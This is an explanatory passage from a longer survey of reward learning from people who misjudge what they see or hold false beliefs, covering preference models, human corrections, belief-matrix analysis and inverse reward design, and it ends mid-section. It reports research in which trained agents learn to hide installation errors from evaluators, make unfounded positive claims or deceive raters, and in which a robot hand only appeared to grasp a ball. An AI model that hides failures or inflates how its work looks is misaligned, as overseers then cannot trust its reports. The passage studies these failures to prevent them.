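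To prevent the learner from moving part of V into r, the proof also uses clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. It compares a long run of one action with a long mixture of the best and worst actions. The proportion at which the judge's preference switches from one to the other determines where that action lies between the worst and the best. This demands a lot of her, because some of these sequences jump between states in ways that no robot could. With Boltzmann choice, short clips can be enough, because how often she picks each clip also shows the size of the difference between them.

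### When the constant matters

Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking of courses of action only if it adds the same total to each. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes the robot gain 1 per step instead, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. The Alignment Theorem avoids this problem by using futures that never end, so a robot that reaches the goal stays in its final state and keeps receiving the constant. An engineer who uses the recovered reward in a task that stops at the goal has to determine the constant some other way.

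A different problem arises if the judge thinks early events have lasting effects. Suppose she believes that getting wet ruins a robot for good, while a dry robot keeps earning 1 per step. The long-run average then depends on how the clip ends, so there is no single r̄. She prefers any clip that ends with a dry robot to any that ends with a wet one, however much the wet robot has already earned. A long enough clip could earn more than any finite difference in V between the two endings, so no finite V can represent this preference and the theorem's first conclusion fails.

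Her choice between two clips of equal length that end in the same state still reveals something about her rewards, because she imagines the same future after both. But the state has to include everything she thinks will matter later. If she remembers that one robot got wet and the learner's description of the final state leaves this out, the values she expects from the two futures no longer cancel. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining her rewards over states the learner can observe is a strong assumption.

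### Two judges on a 5-by-5 grid

To see how much data the method needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. Both thought the robot would make progress on 90% of its steps and stand still on the rest. The second also thought the grid wrapped around, so she overvalued the other corners. Each compared random clips of length 3, using Boltzmann choice and the bootstrapped return.

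The learner recovered the same reward function from both judges. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, even though the grid has only 25 squares. That is about eight times as many comparisons as Knox and colleagues collected from their 50 volunteers. Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder on purpose by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same square.

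They then multiplied the first judge's value estimates by 2, 4 and 8, and learning slowed considerably, because the choices of a judge who cares mostly about the ending reveal little about anything else. If she values two clips' endings equally, an extra reward of 1 in one clip raises the chance that she picks it from 50% to 73%. If that clip's ending is already better by 8, the same reward raises the chance from 99.97% to 99.99%, a difference that would take a very large number of comparisons to detect.

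When every clip ended in the same square, the value estimates cancelled and learning was faster, especially where those estimates were large. But an observer can't infer from these comparisons what the judge expects to happen next, so to learn her beliefs as well, the observer needs some pairs of clips that end in different squares.

The judges were simulated and followed the assumed formula exactly, so the experiment tests the learning method but not whether real people choose this way.

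### If the judge uses a different score

Marklund and Van Roy also examine what happens when a learner assumes the wrong formula. The table shows whether the learner, given unlimited comparisons and the true dynamics, would recover a reward function that matches the judge's preferences.

| How the judge scores clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
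| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are true | Only if her beliefs are true | Only if her beliefs are true |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

In the top row, the bootstrapped model succeeds because it can set V to zero everywhere, which reduces it to partial return. (A judge who ignores the future violates the second axiom as stated, but Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding an imaginary state in which nothing more happens.) The cumulative advantage model can fail badly. Suppose that in a good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving gives zero, but moving leads to a bad state where every action gives a reward of -1. A judge who compares one-step clips and ignores what follows prefers moving. The learner treats this preference as a judgment about long-run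 return and sends the agent to the bad state.

In the bottom row, the error caused by assuming partial return depends on which clips the judge sees. Suppose action a earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state she values at 1, while action b earns 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. She prefers a's clip over b's 82% of the time. If that pair comes up often enough, the learner concludes that a is the more rewarding action, even if her estimates of the future are right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that when all the clips are single steps from a shared starting state, the learner can learn her value estimate instead of her reward.

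The middle row is the hardest for anyone hoping to correct false beliefs. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an agent treats advantages as rewards. Marklund and Van Roy show that this does no harm if the judge's beliefs are true. Whatever the agent does, its expected total advantage equals its expected return minus a fixed amount, so maximising one maximises the other. If the judge's beliefs are false, this equality holds only in the world she imagines, and the agent learns to do what would be best there.

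The corridor shows why bootstrapped return can't help in that case. If a clip shows the robot pushing left in cell 1 and going nowhere, a judge who believes in wrap-around and grades decisions gives it full marks, because under that belief the move should have worked. One who grades outcomes counts a wasted step and a robot still in cell 1, so only the second judge's answer shows that the step was wasted.

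She might also stop believing in wrap-around once she has seen the robot hit the wall. The model keeps her beliefs fixed, but Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending it to a judge who is unsure of the dynamics and learns from the clips. All three scores assume she sees correctly what happened in each clip.

### Which score people use

The evidence that real people use the bootstrapped return is indirect. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, the result of every action was certain, so grading decisions gave the same answer as grading outcomes. The volunteers had also studied the rules, and the researchers excluded those who misunderstood them. The study therefore shows that people look ahead, but it does not show what they do when their predictions are wrong.

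Researchers may be able to teach people which score to use when comparing clips, instead of guessing which one they use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to compare clips by either partial return or regret. Their answers fitted the formula they were taught significantly better than an untrained group's answers did. When people had to apply the training to a new game, only the partial return training still had an effect. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to work out while also learning new rules. Simply rewording the question helped in some settings but not in others. The researchers left bootstrapped return for later work. They also taught everyone the true rules and rewards, so nobody has yet shown that such training helps when the judge's beliefs are false.

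In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a score that lies between the judge's free guess and the true optimum. The score is the reward in the clip plus a noisy estimate of how well the robot would do if it kept behaving as it does now. They argue that a judge needs to know less to apply this score than to apply regret, since she may not know the best policy but can extrapolate from the one she is watching. Their method improves the robot's policy directly from the comparisons, without building a reward model.

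The estimate may be wrong by up to a limit ν, even if the errors are as unhelpful as possible. For a robot that heads straight for the treasure, the judge who believes in wrap-around values cell 1 at 9 instead of the true 3, so ν would have to be at least 6. The bootstrapped return model sets no such limit, but it needs enough comparisons to estimate every V.

### When and how people correct a robot

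A person who grabs a robot's arm and moves it elsewhere is also comparing unfinished courses of action. She has seen part of what the robot was doing, guessed the rest and decided that she could do better. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, extract two kinds of comparison from each correction:

- At each point after she steps in, the corrected motion is better than what the robot had planned.
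- Before she steps in, each moment is worse than the one before it, until she can no longer accept what the robot is doing.

Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm that put blocks into matching holes. They trained a value function on each kind of comparison and tested whether it could identify the hole the person had in mind and predict when the person would intervene. Training on comparisons from after the intervention was better for identifying the hole, with an error of 0.07 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.16 for comparisons from before the intervention. Training on the earlier comparisons was better for predicting the moment of intervention, with an average error of 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the later ones. A combination did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

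The timing of a correction is most useful while the correction is still under way. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used the same study and found that knowing when the person intervened helped them identify the goal from the first touch and direction of push, except when they included the very latest corrections. Timing added nothing once they knew where the person had let go, which was usually close to the hole.

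Both methods assume, among other things, that the supervisor expects the robot to follow a smooth path to the goal, and they describe the robot's motion by comparing it with that path. There is some support for this assumption. Wang and colleagues predicted interventions better when they left out the robot's distance from the goal, which suggests that people respond more to whether the robot is moving as expected than to how far it has left to go. But a supervisor who expects the arm to move differently would intervene at different moments, even if they wanted the same result.

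Assuming that value falls steadily before an intervention also ignores what the supervisor expects to happen next. She may let a robot struggle because she thinks it will recover, or stop one that is doing well because she foresees a collision. In a separate study of robot navigation, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. A late correction can therefore reflect inexperience rather than satisfaction with the robot's earlier behaviour.

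A person's correction is also not always better than the robot action it replaces. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged against a reference for each task. Some of the rest were presumably slips, but others may have been deliberate actions based on a false belief about what would work.

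A supervisor's decision to intervene also depends on what she expects the robot to do. The intervention model in *MILE* (2025) represents these expectations explicitly, and assumes that a person steps in when she thinks her own action would be sufficiently better than the one she expects from the robot. It also assumes that her expectations are accurate, which the paper lists as a limitation. Wang and Fitzgerald adapted the model to estimate those expectations from the data, and the adapted model did worse than the combined method on both tests. This doesn't show that the supervisor's expectations are unimportant, because Wang and Fitzgerald trained all the models to find the hole using the correct answers, so a model could succeed without representing anyone's beliefs correctly.

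The participants held at least one false belief, because the researchers had told them that the robot was learning from their corrections when it was following a fixed script. Someone who believes she is teaching the robot has a reason to correct a small fault that she would otherwise ignore, since she expects the robot to do better next time. Wang and Fitzgerald's comparisons would treat that fault as something she disliked in itself.

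Wang and Fitzgerald's method also learns a value function without a separate reward function. If a supervisor thinks the corridor wraps around, she will stop a robot that is heading right and push it left, and both kinds of comparison will give the left end a high value. The bootstrapped return model would give the left end the same value, but its separate reward function would not depend on her mistake.

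## Interpreting feedback from someone who misjudges what happened

In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged videos of its attempts, and sometimes they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it. The evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they misjudged whether it had. The judge who believed in the wrap-around corridor, by contrast, saw each clip correctly but was wrong about what would happen next.

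### Judging a record instead of the events

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such mistakes in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program learns a return function from people's comparisons, and further training then makes the system score highly on that function. The standard version assumes that people see everything the system did.

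To drop that assumption, call everything that happened the history, h, and whatever the evaluator gets to see the record, o. Several histories can produce the same record. After seeing o, the evaluator gives each history a probability B(h|o). The belief matrix B collects these probabilities, with one row for each record and one column for each history. Every row has to add up to 1, but the probabilities can be as wrong as you like. If G(h) is the return she would assign to a history she fully understood, the return she expects from a record is

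(B·G)(o) = Σ B(h|o) · G(h)

She then makes a Boltzmann choice between records according to these expected returns. A standard learner attaches her judgement of the record to the history behind it. If each history always produces the same record, O(h), then with unlimited comparisons the learner ends up, apart from an added constant, with

G_obs(h) = (B·G)(O(h))

Further training looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs, which is the policy whose records look best to her.

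In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that requires them. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it. To her, installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. Suppose that when CUDA does not appear in the log, she thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or to have hidden a failure.

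| What happened after the drivers went in | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return she expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed successfully | A success message | 11 | 11 |
| The attempt failed in the open | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| The attempt failed and the agent hid it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

She prefers the silent log to the error message 88% of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, trying with errors visible has an average return of 3.5, which she estimates correctly. Trying with errors hidden has an average return of 3, but she estimates it at 4.5, so standard training teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these rewards, open logging would look better to her only if she were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

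### Two ways for training to go wrong

Lang and colleagues measure her mistakes with two quantities. A history's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero if there is no such excess. In the example, she overestimates the hidden failure by 3 and underestimates stopping by 3. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over the histories it produces.

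They use these averages to define two failures, comparing the trained policy with the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more, and it looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the trained policy less, but its true return is lower.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. An agent that overjustifies is like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the time would have been better spent discussing what to do next.

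In the CUDA example, the agent can also learn to waste effort showing that it has nothing to hide. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she values stopping at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly, so training favours the attempt.

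Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the trained policy looks best but is not, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that each history always gives the same record. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so it must have a higher overestimation error (deceptive inflation), a lower underestimation error (overjustification), or both.

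An incomplete view alone does not cause these failures. If the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent was following, knew how the world worked and reasoned perfectly, her errors would average out and the policy that looked best to her would be the best one. In the CUDA example, she would know that this agent always hides its failures and would therefore read every silent log as a failure. She goes wrong because she still gives even odds to a harmless explanation that no longer applies.

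Experiments with language models show similar behaviour. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training a small model, Llama-3-8b, on human feedback raised the share of cases in which it made an explicitly positive claim from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), training agents for task success raised their deception rate to nearly 100% on all three tasks, which included role-playing and online shopping. According to the paper, raters rarely inspect the whole interaction, so actions they cannot see go unpunished. The paper's training method brought the rate close to zero. But neither experiment tests whether modelling an evaluator's beliefs recovers her preferences, because an agent can be honest without anyone having worked out what its raters want.

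### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues work out how much a learner could infer if it knew the belief matrix B and so could stop treating the evaluator's judgement of a record as a judgement of the history. With unlimited comparisons, it could determine B·G up to an added constant. It therefore could not detect a change to G that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every record. The set of all such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B.

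The simplest case has three histories, two of which look alike. Suppose a cleaning robot can put dust in the bin, sweep it under the rug or leave it on the floor. Someone who sees a clean floor thinks there is a 75% chance that the dust is in the bin. Her belief matrix is

| Record | Dust in the bin | Dust under the rug | Dust on the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean floor | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
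| Dusty floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose cleaning the floor properly is worth 8 to her, sweeping the dust under the rug is worth 0, and leaving the floor dusty is worth 1. When she sees a clean floor, she thinks there is a 75% chance it was cleaned properly and a 25% chance the dust is under the rug, so she expects a value of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6. She expects 1 from a dusty floor. She would expect the same if the three histories were worth 4, 12 and 1, because 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 is also 6. Asking her to compare more clean and dusty floors would therefore not reveal which set of values is hers. A robot trained on the second set would sweep everything under the rug, which is the worst option on her true values.

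Knowing her beliefs can even leave the learner worse off. If she valued the bin and the rug equally, standard training would learn the right values by accident. A learner that models her beliefs could still fit her feedback while assigning the two very different values.

Longer tasks can have less ambiguity, because the same state, with the same reward, turns up in many histories. Write Γ for the matrix that turns a reward function into a return function. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward function could produce. The ambiguity consists of the changes that meet both conditions:

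ker B ∩ im Γ

A change to the return function that is undetectable from her feedback must average to zero under her beliefs and come from a consistent set of rewards. If only the zero change meets both conditions, her feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which this happens. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on for it. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails, so a log without it can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The evaluator's rating of such a log reveals only an average of the values she gives these two outcomes. But she also rates logs in which Python installs and NumPy then visibly fails, and the learner can work out from other comparisons how much a visible failure lowers her rating. Adding that amount back gives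 the value of stopping after Python. The learner can then subtract this value's share from the average to find the value of a silent success.

That solution doesn't work in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same to the person giving feedback whether or not the agent switched off error messages, and none of her other feedback depends on the reward for either kind of success. If she thinks both kinds are equally likely, rewards of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off fit her feedback as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. An agent trained on the wrong pair would hide its errors, even though the learner knew her beliefs exactly.

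A learner can sometimes work out how much a person values each of two events that always look alike to her, if her beliefs about them differ from one record to another. Suppose the log is blank for one step, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did X and a 20% chance that it did Y. If the log is blank for two steps, she knows the agent did both. She values the one-step gap at 4 and the two-step gap at 5. The learner has two equations, 0.8x + 0.2y = 4 and x + y = 5, so X must be worth 5 to her and Y must be worth 0.

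### Four simulated tests

Lang and colleagues compared standard training with a version that used the evaluator's true belief matrix, simulating two cases of the CUDA task and two of the NumPy task. In the NumPy task, success raises the evaluator's reward by 5 and failure lowers it by 1. The agent can also request a long log that proves success, but reading it lowers the reward by 1. Half of all NumPy installations succeed.

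| Case | Best policy | Standard training | Training with her beliefs modelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA succeeds 50% of the time; she thinks silence hides a failure with 50% probability | Install openly | Install and hide errors | Install and hide errors |
| CUDA succeeds 10% of the time; she thinks silence hides a failure with 90% probability | Stop after the drivers | Install openly | Stop after the drivers |
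| She thinks silence means NumPy is installed with 90% probability | Install with the short log | Stop after Python | Install with the short log |
| She thinks silence means NumPy is installed with 10% probability | Install with the short log | Install with the long log | Install with the short log |

In the third case, she is trusting, so doing nothing looks almost as good to her as a certain success, while she might see a real attempt fail. In the fourth, she is suspicious, so it is worth giving her a long log even though it annoys her.

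Modelling her beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, but the second was luck, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Both CUDA cases have the ambiguity described above, and in one of them the learner happened to settle on a harmless return function. The evaluator was also simulated, and the learner received her exact beliefs and her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories. The tests support the theory's account of where ambiguity remains, but they provide no evidence that anyone could obtain a real evaluator's belief matrix.

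A learner would have to work with an approximate one. For that situation, Lang and colleagues prove a robustness theorem, which applies only if the ambiguity is zero. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most a sufficiently small ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns, and Q depends on the belief matrix and on which return functions are possible. So a small enough error about her beliefs causes only a small error about her preferences, but Q can be very large if her beliefs barely distinguish between histories.

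For example, the true returns of two histories differ by 3, and a person sees two noisy records, each pointing to a different history. If she believes each record is correct with probability b, the returns she expects from them differ by 3(2b − 1). At b = 2/3, that difference is 1. A learner that estimates b as 0.70 divides 1 by 0.40 and infers a true difference of 2.5, which is close to 3. At b = 0.51, the difference she expects is only 0.06. A learner that estimates b as 0.52 divides 0.06 by 0.04 and infers 1.5, half the true difference, even though its estimate of b was closer.

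### Beliefs about features

A real log may have thousands of lines, and no evaluator has a probability in mind for every history that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand grasped the ball. If the learner knows she believed the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute her approval to grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

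Each feature i has a true strength λᵢ(h) in a history and a weight wᵢ, which is how much she likes it. The return is the weighted sum

G(h) = Σ λᵢ(h) · wᵢ

Lang and Forré call the rule that gives every history its true feature strengths her ontology. Her feedback depends on the strengths she believes are present in what she sees, εᵢ(o):

score(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · wᵢ

A human belief model consists of the features, the ontology, the feature beliefs and any limits on the weights. The learner must know all of these to solve for the weights. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that the human can give her score as a number instead of choosing between two options.

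In the first example, a child called Alice scores four children's stories, and the learner has her estimates of how strongly each feature is present.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is an equation. The weights for non-linear storytelling and moral lessons add up to 1 (story 2), and three times the first weight plus twice the second is 4 (story 4). Together these give 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 3 then gives 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. Four scores are enough to predict what Alice would think of any story whose features the learner can measure.

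The learner also wouldn't need story 3 if it had general information about children, for example that those who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa. The weight of −1 for moral lessons would then imply a weight of 1 for scariness.

A belief model is complete if the evaluator's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function. This holds if the true features of every possible history can be built by scaling and adding up her feature beliefs about the examples she sees, even if she misunderstands some of those examples.

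### A vulnerability nobody noticed

In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of computer code. She cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but she misses it and believes the block is just valid. She therefore believes that none of the four blocks has a vulnerability, so the weight on that feature is multiplied by zero in every score. We can work out the other three weights from her scores, but the weight on vulnerabilities could be anything, including a large positive number. An agent trained with that weight would write insecure code on purpose.

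Adding one block whose vulnerability she does notice makes the model complete. Suppose a vulnerability is worth −10 to her and validity is worth 3. She gives the block with the missed vulnerability a score of 3 and the new block a score of −7. Given that she saw only a valid program in the first case, the learner infers that validity is worth 3. It then subtracts 3 from −7 to get −10 for the vulnerability. It can now correct her first score to −7, since that block was also valid and had a vulnerability.

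A learner that assumed she had noticed everything would do much worse. From the original four blocks, it would infer that she does not mind vulnerabilities, because she gave a vulnerable block the full score for validity. With the fifth block, it would have two programs with the same features but scores of 3 and −7. Least squares would then give vulnerabilities a weight of −5, half the true penalty.

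The correction works only if the learner knows which vulnerability she missed and which she noticed. The learner must also be able to detect vulnerabilities itself to apply the weight to new code.

### When the learner has only a substitute model

Nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré look for conditions under which a substitute can stand in for her true belief model. The substitute covers the true model if, for any weights she might give her features, some weights on the substitute's features produce the same returns for all histories and the same scores for everything she sees. If the substitute is also complete, any of its weights that reproduce her scores give the right return function, even if its features are not hers.

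In the worked example, a robot hand on a 2-by-2 grid should press a button. The evaluator watches from below, so she can tell left from right but cannot tell the two rows apart. She cares about where the hand is relative to the button, regardless of the scene's orientation. The substitute has a separate reward for every arrangement of hand and button, except that arrangements that are rotations or mirror images of each other must have equal rewards. If only pressing can earn a reward, this substitute covers her model and is complete.

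A more flexible substitute that drops the requirement of equal rewards still covers her model, but it is no longer complete because it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. She cannot tell the two arrangements apart from below, so these rewards average to zero and her scores stay the same. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A broad model is more likely to include how she actually sees things, but using it may require more varied feedback or stronger assumptions about her weights.

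### A proposal to use a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. The features would be the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Earlier research gives this idea some support, having found that weighted sums of activations often correspond to concepts people use.

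The method uses two versions of the network. One takes the full history as input and represents the true features, while the other takes only what the evaluator saw and represents her beliefs. A program finds weights that turn the second network's activations into her scores, then applies the same weights to the first network's activations to score full histories. This works only if the same linear map turns the first network's activations into the true features and the second network's activations into the features she believes are there.

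The second network should therefore miss what she misses. If she overlooks a vulnerability and the network registers it, the program will attach her approval to the vulnerability, just like the learner that assumed she had noticed everything. Lang and Forré offer three ways to build this network:

- Use the same network for both jobs, but show the second copy only the evaluator's record. This suits cases where she lacks information that no amount of skill could recover from the record.
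- Instruct the second copy to think about the input like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so.
- Use an earlier and less capable version of the network, which may have the same blind spots as she does.

The first option is close to ordinary training on human feedback, except that while the reward model learns from the evaluator's scores, it receives only what she saw, and afterwards it receives full histories.

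The second option may fail because a network can imitate a person's answers without sharing the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré cite studies in which a network's activations revealed whether a statement was true even when its answer was false. As evidence on the other side, they cite a network trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose activations also helped predict human brain activity during the same tasks. An earlier version of a network might be less capable than the evaluator at some things and more capable at others, in which case its blind spots would differ from the evaluator's.

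Even a perfect imitation of her beliefs would not be enough unless every harmful feature that could occur sometimes appeared in a form she recognised. If her feedback consists of choices, it fixes her scores only up to a constant. It therefore cannot rule out a change in the weights that adds the same amount to every record's score, even though that change may add different amounts to the scores of different full histories.

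Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary idea and report no experiments on it. They recommend starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs researchers choose, so that researchers can use the theory to predict how much ambiguity should remain. Researchers could then vary how much the evaluator sees and compare the results with standard training. A separate experiment would test the assumption Lang and Forré consider most precarious, that a network can be made to share an evaluator's blind spots. Researchers would take a tool that translates a capable network's activations into readable features, apply it to the network that stands in for the evaluator, and check whether the resulting features match her beliefs.

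## Interpreting a written reward function

Engineers also write reward functions by hand, and what they write depends on what they believe about the robot's surroundings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off grass where possible. She expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into lava.

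Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the function Alice wrote, the proxy reward, as evidence about her true reward function. They interpret the proxy in light of the training environment, the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

### Working back from the proxy

The method assumes that a designer is likelier to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment earns a higher true return. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the proxy's weights. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes a robot takes in the training environment M̃ when it pursues w̃. The likelihood is a Boltzmann choice among proxies:

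P(w̃|w,M̃) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w·φ̃ is the true return of the proxy's behaviour, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w|w̃,M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose a path and a shortcut both lead to the target, first at the training site and then at a new site with lava.

| Route | Steps | Dirt cells | Grass cells | Lava cells |
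| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training site, path | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Training site, short cut | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New site, path | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| New site, short cut | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each step subtracts 1 from Alice's reward. The robot doesn't know whether she also dislikes grass (a weight of 0 or −2 per cell) or how she values lava (−10, 0 or 10 per cell), and it starts by giving the possibilities equal probability. For simplicity, she can choose between only two proxies. Both subtract 1 per step, but one also subtracts 2 per grass cell and the other 2 per dirt cell. She writes the one that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the path, whereas the other would have sent it across the grass.

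If she dislikes grass, the path is worth −4 to her and the short cut −6, so with β = 1 she would write this proxy 88% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the path is still worth −4 but the short cut is worth −2, so she would write it only 12% of the time. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that she dislikes grass is 88%. The two likelihoods differ only in their denominator, Z. The numerator is exp(−4) in both cases because a robot on the path crosses no grass.

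Neither training route crosses lava, so the true lava weight doesn't affect which proxy she would write. Its three possible values therefore keep their prior probabilities of one third each, even though her proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

With realistic proxies, Z is very hard to compute. It is a sum over proxies, of which there may be infinitely many, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy's behaviour as β expert demonstrations and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes.

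### Planning for the worst case

At the new site, the path scores −4 under the proxy and the short cut scores −2, so a robot that follows the proxy literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises its expected reward under the posterior also crosses, because the lava weight averages zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The short cut could be worth as little as −12, so the robot takes the path. It would also take the path if the unfamiliar terrain were really worth 10, and they acknowledge that such a robot would avoid a giant pot of gold.

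This kind of planning depends on where a feature's zero point is. Suppose a programmer subtracts 1 from every route's lava count, so that the path counts as −1 and the short cut as 0. For any given weights, both routes' rewards change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But the path's worst case is now −14, at a lava weight of 10, and the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each route against a reference. The average features of the proxy's behaviour in training worked best of the three references they compared.

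They tested the method on simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. The score was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four tests:

- The robot had a detector for every terrain, including lava, but the training maps contained no lava.
- The robot had two sets of sensors that agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one set and like grass to the other.
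- The robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The researchers fitted a proxy to 1,000 examples, with values of 1 for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- The robot saw the same 50 numbers, but first classified each cell as target, dirt or grass.

Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava in the first two tests and also did better than literal planning when there was no lava detector. Every method did worse in the fourth test, where the robot could mistake lava for the target. The designers were simulated. The only unfamiliar terrain was dangerous, so the score could not measure how much worse the robot would do by avoiding harmless terrain.

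Later methods use people's feedback or limit how much the robot relies on the proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions for the designer to answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's comparisons to correct a proxy only where it scores a step too highly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens training updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong.

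### A designer who is wrong about the training site

In the lava example, Alice falsely believes that the robot will never meet lava. Inverse reward design can allow for this only because the robot knows exactly which environment she had in mind. The method takes that environment, M̃, as given and does not infer it.

Now suppose she is wrong about the training site. She doesn't mind grass, but she thinks the robot's wheels slip on it and each grass cell takes three steps. She expects the short cut to take six steps, so she writes the proxy that penalises grass to keep the robot off slow ground. She won't discover her mistake from a test run, because the robot takes the path, as she expected.

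The robot knows that the short cut takes two steps and assumes that Alice knows it too. It repeats the earlier calculation and concludes that there is an 88% probability that she dislikes grass. It will then go around lawns she would have been happy for it to cross.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models many kinds of feedback as a choice among options, with a grounding function that maps each option to robot behaviour. A written reward function is mapped to the behaviour it produces in the training environment. A designer with false beliefs about that environment chooses a reward function by the behaviour it would produce in the environment she believes in, so her error can be located in the grounding function.

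To infer her beliefs as well, one can replace M̃ with an unknown believed environment M_b:

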